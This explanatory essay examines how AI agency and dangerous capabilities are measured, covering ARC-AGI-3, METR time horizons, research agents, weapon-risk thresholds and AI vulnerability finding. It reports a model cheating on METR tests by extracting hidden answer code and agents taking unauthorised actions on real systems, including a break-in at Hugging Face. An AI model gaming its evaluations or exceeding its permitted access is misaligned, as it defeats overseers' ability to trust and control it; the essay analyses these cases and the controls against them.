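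Reinforcement learning on checkable problems probably strengthens some of these abilities more than others. Training on long proofs rewards planning, persistence and abandoning methods that fail. But the problem statement supplies the goal, and checking only the final answer doesn't reveal whether the agent followed the rules while reaching it. If nothing else in training made up for this, we would expect agents that work hard and recover well from small errors, but often misjudge what people want or what they are allowed to do.

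### Games without instructions

The best-known test of learning how an environment works is the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

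Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them fully solved it the first time they saw it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people have solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. The median attempt took only 7.4 minutes.

The score measures how efficiently the player learns. For each level that an agent completes, the score is

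S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for that level, and an unfinished level gets nothing. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total, so an agent that completed only the first level of every game, as efficiently as people do, would score about 6.7%. When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. It evidently couldn't manage even the introductory levels with anything like human efficiency.

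Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness (or scaffold), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model sees the game, makes a move and carries forward any notes it wrote. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that they still fit.

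The model was the same in both cases, and neither harness contained advice about the games, so most of the 37-point gap seems to come from memory. On the Standard harness, Astra repeatedly lost its earlier reasoning and had to rely on its notes. With the adapter, even its lowest reasoning setting scored 96.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than the best setting without the adapter. The human players could remember what they had been thinking, so the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The Standard score is better for comparing models with each other. TNW criticises reports, including its own, that set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol had played on the Standard harness.

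A harness can also improve a score by supplying strategy. In March, researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. Someone who saw only the 97.1% score might have credited the model with learning that the researchers had partly done for it. The Provider Adapter is much less open to this objection because it preserves the model's reasoning and supplies no strategy.

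Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. Astra also invented a shorthand for recording where objects were and what it planned to do with them.

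Some doubt remains about how unfamiliar the games were. The foundation warned in March that a developer could train a model on huge numbers of similar games, which would raise its score without improving anything else. It believes something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its two earlier sets of puzzles. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which reduces the problem, but outsiders can't inspect all of a model's training.

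The score also combines several parts of agency. A player who presses the wrong key may have misunderstood the goal or the rules, or planned badly, and a recording of the moves doesn't show which. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) tries to separate these causes in people by having them think aloud as they play. For AI systems, an evaluator could tell the agent the goal in half the games and compare the scores.

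The games hardly test two parts of agency. Every game has a definite winning condition and the agent's instructions tell it to win, so it has to discover what winning consists of but never has to decide whether winning is what anyone wants. It also has no other people's property to respect. ARC Prize itself says the games are closed-ended and predictable in a way the real world isn't, and that it doesn't regard Astra as a general intelligence.

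### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent several times each, and fits a curve to the agent's results. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

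The curve is logistic, which means that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −b × log₂(t/h)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Each time the task doubles in length, the logarithm of the odds falls by b.

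METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes, on its original set of tasks. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The difference between these two lengths gives the slope:

1. At 80%, the odds of success are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386.
2. Going from 289 minutes to 27 means halving the length log₂(289/27) = 3.42 times.
3. So b = 1.386/3.42 = 0.405, and each doubling multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.405), or about two-thirds.

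The same slope gives the task length at which the model would succeed 95% of the time. Those odds are 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.944. Dividing by 0.405 gives about 7.3 halvings, which reduces 289 minutes to about 1.9. This figure is an extrapolation from the shape of the curve, not a METR measurement. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon either, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. If one short task in twenty had a broken scoring program, a perfect agent would score only 95%.

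Extending the curve to longer tasks gives Opus 4.5 about a 22% chance of completing one that would take a person 40 hours. This is also an extrapolation, but it shows how an agent could sometimes complete a week's work and still fail one in five half-hour tasks. A single success on a long project is therefore poor evidence that the agent can be trusted with short tasks on its own.

The forum post *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed from this data* points out that the 80% horizon was still about half an hour, almost the same as for the previous leading model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Between the same two models, the 50% horizon rose from 173 minutes to 289. This suggests that success on long tasks can improve without much gain in reliability. However, this compares only two models, and the 95% interval for the 289 minutes ran from 110 to 1,268. Over a longer period, METR finds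 that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 16 hours may take an agent an afternoon. The term is easily misunderstood when results are described as working time, as when Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR as finding that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for 'at least' 16 hours".

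The 50% chance is also an average across tasks, and an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing which kind of task an agent faces may therefore be more useful than knowing how long the task is.

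A long task does require some persistence. METR wants long tasks to be like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault and the agent has to remember what it has tried. Soares's claim that long tasks require a system to keep finding ways back towards its target is about tasks of this kind. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. By this standard, the Navier–Stokes agents' total working time is little evidence of how long a project any one of them could have sustained, because thousands of them worked in parallel.

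Almost all of METR's tasks are still set problems, however. They are self-contained, the instructions are clear and a program marks the result. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would be quicker. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Code can also pass every automatic test and still be hard to maintain, and agents' results dropped substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on such tests.

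METR is also running out of hard tasks. Its January 2026 set has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Since May it has warned that any time horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

Cheating made the problem worse in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. By cheating, METR means exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, the model dug out hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. It calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

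| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability would support excluding the cheating, since an agent that steals the answer hasn't attempted the task. But that removes the results from several of the most informative long tasks, and an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours is too wide to be useful. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend, and concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

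### Research without an answer key

Research usually starts with a question that has no checkable answer, and a researcher has to decide what would count as one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this kind of work. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made them public. They gave each team's research question to an AI agent, and researchers from the original team then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has shifted away from what it was built to handle.

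The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments, and internet access. Both did all the engineering. They rented and repaired computing equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to patch a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

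The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents had started with sensible ideas, much like their own early ones, but went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on data shifts tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then spent most of its remaining time, more than a hundred hours, on a paper arguing that no such method could work, which one reviewer called a "huge leap".

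The agents were good at recovering from small errors, such as a crashed machine or a faulty experiment, but bad at recovering from large ones. Neither agent started again with a new approach, even though an AI reviewer they consulted throughout never recommended accepting their drafts. Instead, they added caveats and made smaller claims.

The agents also seemed not to know what a good paper was. The AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents treated all the complaints as about equally important. The instructions clearly stated the goal, which was to write a paper good enough for the conference, but the agents failed to work out what that meant. Doing so requires knowing the field.

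The agents' persistence was uneven. They revised their papers repeatedly but stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also lost track of their instructions. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw most of the same failures. Sol also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending all of it in just over two days and leaving nearly a hundred hours unused. It did find a real set of shifted data to work with, a clear improvement.

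Two rejections are very little evidence about how often such agents would succeed. By the conventional 5% standard, they rule out only success rates above 78%. The records of the agents' work are more informative, because the same mistakes appeared in every run. But the study had no human comparison. The original teams had worked for months, and a good researcher with six days might also have produced a weak paper. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the paper, and they had already answered its question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and that their collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or something else.

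Kirgis and colleagues didn't test Anthropic's strongest models or GPT-6 Astra, which came out a few weeks later. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is some reason to expect it to learn better from failed experiments. It is much less reason to expect Astra to identify which results are worth publishing, because every game signalled when Astra had won.

### The companies' own figures

AI companies have far more evidence than outsiders about agents doing research, because their staff use agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI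 Research Intern Is Here* notes, this ratio shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention during the six months OpenAI studied. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge each task's outcome and length, and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. Because the figure covers only successes, it doesn't give the share of all tasks that agents completed alone. If, hypothetically, agents succeeded at 60% of these tasks and half of those successes involved help, they would have completed only 30% alone.

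An intervention doesn't always mean the agent was failing. A researcher may have changed her mind about what she wanted, or seen a quicker way. A count of interventions combines these cases with rescues of an agent that has spent three hours on the wrong problem. To tell them apart, OpenAI could run a random sample of tasks without intervening and see how many still succeeded.

OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. This fits with its statement that people still set the research priorities. But a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out, so planning would be a small share of an agent's output even if the agent did all of it.

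Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic cites Claude's rising success rate in "open-ended" sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, as evidence that AI is beginning to improve itself. Here too, a language model judged which sessions succeeded, and it may overrate work by a similar model. If outside researchers rated a sample of the same sessions, we would know how far to trust the trend.

For now, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think that benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have automated. They propose tracking other measures, such as capital's share of research spending. If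 agents were replacing researchers, we would expect that share to rise as companies spent relatively more on computers and less on salaries.

### Unauthorised actions

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing took unauthorised actions on real computer systems outside the tests.

When an agent ends up somewhere its testers never meant it to go, that is good evidence of persistence, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is unlikely to get there. It is also evidence of poor respect for limits. The agent may have known that the system was off limits and carried on anyway, or it may have wrongly believed that the system was part of the exercise. In the second case it failed to learn its environment, and clearer boundaries might be enough to prevent a repeat.

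The incidents are much weaker evidence of broad competence. They involved computing, where these models have had the most practice and an agent finds out within seconds whether a command has worked. A system that was excellent with computers but hopeless at most other things might be almost as likely as a general one to do the same, so the incidents barely change the odds that a system is general. Companies also run many tests, so even a very rare lapse would probably turn up eventually.

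An agent's respect for limits can also vary with the setting. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a record rate on METR's automatically marked tasks, but in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly. That was only one run, and the instructions were different, but an agent may find more to exploit in a program that checks answers than in an expert who reads the whole paper. If so, automatically marked tests could overstate how often an agent would cheat when a person reads its work. Good behavior during a week of research would also be weak evidence that the same agent would behave well in a test it could win by cheating.

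## What makes a capability dangerous

An AI system can be dangerous without having agency, because a person can supply the goal, and without being good at many things. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed this with MegaSyn, their software for inventing drugs. MegaSyn proposes molecules and scores them, and a molecule normally loses points if it looks poisonous. The researchers reversed that part of the scoring so that the software searched for poisons. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, a 2015 Mac running the software proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules.

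Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, published the result as a warning. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so the predicted toxicity of the new ones is unconfirmed, but the study showed how easily someone can redirect such software, the hazard that the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* emphasises. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thought the alarm unreasonable because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. That is a fair reason to doubt that the software adds much to the danger, since a person who can't make VX gains little from a list of alternatives. But the study still shows that a system can be dangerous without being general. MegaSyn can't hold a conversation, and an evaluator who tested it only for general competence would have missed the danger.

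A system can also do many kinds of work without adding much to a particular danger. Claude Sonnet 5 is a general-purpose language model, but Anthropic believes, with some uncertainty, that it gives only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons.

| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Deep Blue, which could only play chess | MegaSyn, with its toxicity score reversed |
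| **Fairly general** | Claude Sonnet 5, for chemical and biological weapons | GPT-6 Astra, for cyberattacks, without its safeguards |

A system's place in the table depends on the harm. For example, Sonnet 5 might be much more useful to a fraudster than to a poisoner.

### A chain of steps

To carry out a chemical attack, someone has to design or choose a weapon, obtain the materials, make it and deliver it. A threat model can give each step a number, the chance that a particular kind of person would get through it. The chance of completing the whole chain is

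P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of passing one step for someone who has passed all the earlier ones. In this example, with invented numbers, design is the hardest intellectual step:

| Step | No AI | AI helps with design | AI helps with every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Materials | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Making it | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Delivery | 40% | 40% | 60% |
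| All four | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.1% |

An AI system that helps only with designing a weapon raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000. Even perfect help with design could raise it only to 10 in 1,000, because most people would still fail to make the weapon. That difficult physical step keeps the chance low, but people with the system's help are still nine times as likely to succeed.

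If the system helps with every step, the chance of success is 81 times what it was without AI. Help with design multiplies it by nine, and help with the other three steps multiplies it by another nine (1.5 × 4 × 1.5). Moderate help with the three ordinary steps therefore matters as much as outstanding help with the one that takes brilliance. Generality can make a system more dangerous because a general system may be of some use at every stage, whereas one that only does chemistry can't help anyone plan a journey.

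A general system can also let people use narrow tools they couldn't use alone. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly run specialised biology software themselves, where earlier models could only explain how to use it. Such software can already produce working designs. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute tested 285 AI-designed viruses of a kind that infects bacteria and can't infect people, and 16 worked.

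The calculation goes wrong if it treats the steps as independent when the same people tend to succeed at several of them. Suppose that 5% of those who try are trained chemists, that all of them and nobody else could make the weapon, and that 80% of them could already design it. Without AI, 4% of the whole group could both design and make the weapon. Raising everyone's chance of designing it to 90% would increase this only to 4.5%, because nearly all the help would go to people who could not make it.

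The number of steps in an attack also affects who is most likely to succeed. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) compare the biological threat from a few powerful actors with the threat from many weak ones. Suppose a powerful actor has a 90% chance of passing each step and a weak one has a 10% chance, but there are 10,000 weak actors for every powerful one. If everyone tries an eight-step attack, the expected number of successes is 0.43 for the powerful actor and 0.0001 for all the weak ones together. With three steps, it is 0.73 for the powerful actor and 10 for the weak ones. Their more detailed model shows the same pattern, with weak actors quickly overtaking powerful ones as the number of steps falls. An AI system that reliably did five of the eight steps for anyone who asked could have much the same effect as shortening the attack to three steps.

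### A trial with novices

Researchers can measure part of such a chain by giving some people an AI system and others only the internet. The improvement from the AI system is called uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its known genetic sequence. They worked with a safe virus that can't reproduce by itself.

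The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants received no training in the tasks and had to work out for themselves which equipment and materials they needed.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the account by the organisation that ran the trial, gives the results for each task:

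| Task | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| All three | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore added an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all the tasks. It suggests that language models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have helped a good deal or slightly hindered people, but they probably didn't make novices three times as likely to succeed.

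The trial also shows why the steps of a chain can't always be treated as unrelated. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. If success at producing the virus had otherwise been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about 3% of those with models and 2% of those without would have completed everything. The actual rates were about two and three times as high, respectively, which suggests that the same capable or persistent people tended to succeed at both.

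AI help made a much larger difference to work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. We can't compare the 4.16 directly with the 1.4, because the first measures accuracy on tests and the second measures success in a laboratory. But the pattern is what we would expect if models helped much more with intellectual steps than with physical ones.

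A later analysis of the laboratory trial complicates that explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA task, 56 participants using models asked for the right materials, but many of them also asked for wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 settled on a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of those with a workable plan but 21% of those who asked for the right materials. The lower figure had made clumsy laboratory work look like the main problem. The 29 may also have been better than the others at laboratory work, so correct advice for everyone might not have produced a 41% success rate.

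Choosing the materials is an intellectual step, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models yet. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. It is also not direct evidence about experts, who would waste less time on bad advice and need less help with the physical steps. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months and starting to develop trials with experts now.

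### The developers' thresholds

AI companies can't wait for a trial each time they release a model, so they set thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, explains that this threshold concerns weapons people have already developed. The second threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

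Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold in 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the old version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new version, a model reaches the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. That sounds considerably harder than helping a team that already has experts, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

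In *Claude Fable 5*, its safety report on the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats their technology as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It calls the finding on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and it thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model could thus seriously help capable attackers and still fall below the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic also treated the later Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, and it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

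OpenAI's corresponding levels are High and Critical. In cybersecurity, High roughly means that a model removes existing obstacles to carrying out attacks on a large scale. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is to invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

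On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI concluded that it had. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. It had also combined several operating system flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

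The August and September announcements used the same threshold, but only the second reported that the model had met it. Other judgements of danger also differ in what they rest on:

| Judgement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 needs stricter safeguards (2025) | Anthropic couldn't rule out that it would help with weapons |
| Mythos 5 counts as CB-1 | Precaution, based on indirect tests |
| Mythos 5 is below CB-2 | Tests and expert judgement didn't establish the ability |
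| Astra may be Critical (August) | OpenAI couldn't rule it out |
| Astra is Critical (September) | Demonstrated attacks on a few well-protected targets |

The first entry comes from Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4. The CB-1 judgement for Mythos 5 has to be indirect, because a full demonstration would require someone with basic training to make a weapon of mass destruction, so it does not prove that a student could make one. Nor does the CB-2 judgement prove that Mythos 5 lacks the CB-2 capability, since the testers may have missed a better way of using the model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of a similar finding for Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends on tests that take a lot of human work. Such tests are hard to repeat with many different prompts and tools.

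OpenAI's September judgement has the most direct support, but it still involves some extrapolation. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the published examples come from a handful of programs. OpenAI also doesn't say how much the experts directed the model during those tests. Still, a company that made this judgement only after a model had broken into many critical systems would have waited too long.

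### Intelligence, power and access

These thresholds classify models mainly by what they can do. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think harm depends more on how much power people give a system. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and rejects the common picture of it as a separate species. It distinguishes a system's capability from its power, and attributes human power to the use of tools. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but can do far more because they have better tools.

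If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, developers and users can limit the harm from a very capable system without making it less capable. They can give it only the access its task requires, record and monitor what it does, and install fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong. Society can also defend the steps that AI doesn't control, which is part of what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. In the invented example, AI help with every step raised an attacker's chance of success to 8.1%. If governments and suppliers then cut the chance of obtaining the materials from 75% to 7.5%, the overall chance would fall to 0.81%, slightly less than when the AI helped only with design. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this approach to trying to stop powerful AI from spreading, which they think concentrates power and makes everyone depend on a few defences that could fail.

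Some readers have taken the title *AI as Normal Technology* to mean that AI will change little. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the phrase isn't meant to trivialise the work of adapting to AI, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

One objection is that people will give AI systems power because doing so is useful. A company gets more out of an agent that can pay suppliers than one that has to ask permission for every invoice. The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* points out that Narayanan himself seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of an executive like Apple's Tim Cook. A system that makes those decisions has a lot of power, whether or not it is unusually intelligent.

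Another objection is that a capable system may obtain access that nobody gave it. This is clearest in cybersecurity, where skill consists largely of getting into systems that are supposed to be closed. Limits on access are a weaker protection against a model that is good at getting round them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as a reason for stronger containment. OpenAI now plans both for malicious people using Astra to cause severe harm and for the model causing it through its own unauthorised actions, even before release.

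Narayanan and Kapoor, who want better controls, could reply that the July incident is a case of poor ones. OpenAI's later tests give this reply some support, since the company believes the safeguards it already used for its public products would have prevented the break-in. Whether controls will keep working depends on how quickly they improve compared with the systems they restrain, and on whether companies will use them when they are expensive. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, but a competitor further behind might have been less willing to wait.

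## Finding software vulnerabilities as a test of the distinctions

Attacking software takes several different abilities, and researchers have tested AI models on most of them. A burglar who wants to rob a warehouse has to choose which of its many windows to inspect, notice a loose latch, check that the window really opens, climb through it, and carry off the goods while guards patrol the building. He may be very good at noticing latches and hopeless at avoiding guards. An attack on a computer system has similar stages:

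- Search. The attacker decides which parts of a large codebase (a program's source code) to examine.
- Recognition. The attacker sees that a particular piece of code is flawed.
- Confirmation. The attacker shows that the flaw is real, often by making the program crash.
- Exploitation. The attacker turns the flaw into a working attack, called an exploit.
- Operation. The attacker moves through an organisation's network towards a goal, while its staff and security software try to prevent this.

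Much of the dispute about Claude Mythos Preview arose because people used results from one stage as evidence about another.

### What Anthropic claimed

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's claims on 7 April in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities that it rated as high or critical in severity. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and another had been in FreeBSD, a related system, for 17.

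The scaffold did part of the searching. The model first rated each file in a codebase from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate copies then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated files, and could run the program to test their ideas. A final copy discarded trivial reports. About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

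Outsiders could check very little of this at the time, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities had not yet been patched and Anthropic kept their details secret. Its contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. But Anthropic sends the most severe reports to reviewers first, so these 198 may not be typical of the thousands of reports overall.

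The largest improvement over earlier models was in exploitation. Given flaws already found in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could reach from another computer, but after several thousand scans it hadn't turned any of them into a working remote attack.

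How the model acquired this skill affects what else it can probably do. Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities, and attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, the model acquired a skill nobody was aiming for, and it may have other untested ones. If Anthropic had instead trained the model on thousands of exploits, the Firefox result would mainly show that such training works.

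However, breaking a program takes much the same knowledge as debugging one. In the experiments with small models, training in code helped with mathematics and science but not with law or medicine. So we would expect a model that improves at programming to improve at attacking software too, even if most abilities were quite separate. Anthropic's explanation supports generality within computing much more than generality across all work. Outsiders also can't inspect the training data, and a model "not explicitly" trained to attack software could still have had a great deal of practice at debugging.

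If skill at finding vulnerabilities comes with skill at programming, a developer can't prevent it just by leaving security exercises out of the training. Any company that builds a sufficiently good coding model may also end up with one that is good at attacking software.

### Recognising a flaw in isolated code

Within days, the security company AISLE argued that much cheaper models could do a large part of the same work. AISLE sells a competing system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, which can run on various companies' models, so it benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports a test by Fort, AISLE's founder. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the flawed function (a self-contained piece of code) from FreeBSD, explained that it handled data from the network, and asked them to assess its security. Each model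 answered in a single response, without tools.

All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, even though the prompt hinted at where the problem lay. Only one model explained it fully and one other explained part of it. Fort later gave most of the models the repaired FreeBSD function as well, to see if they would recognise that it was now safe:

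| Model | Grade for the OpenBSD flaw | Correct about repaired FreeBSD code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ (full explanation) | 3 of 3 runs |
| Kimi K2 | A− (partial explanation) | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20b | C | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | D | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | F | 2 of 3 |

The FreeBSD flaw is a familiar mistake in which the program doesn't check that incoming data will fit into the space set aside for it. Recognising the OpenBSD flaw takes several steps of reasoning about what happens when numbers become too large. How long a flaw has survived is a poor measure of how hard it is to recognise. The FreeBSD flaw lasted 17 years, perhaps because nobody with the right knowledge had read that function closely.

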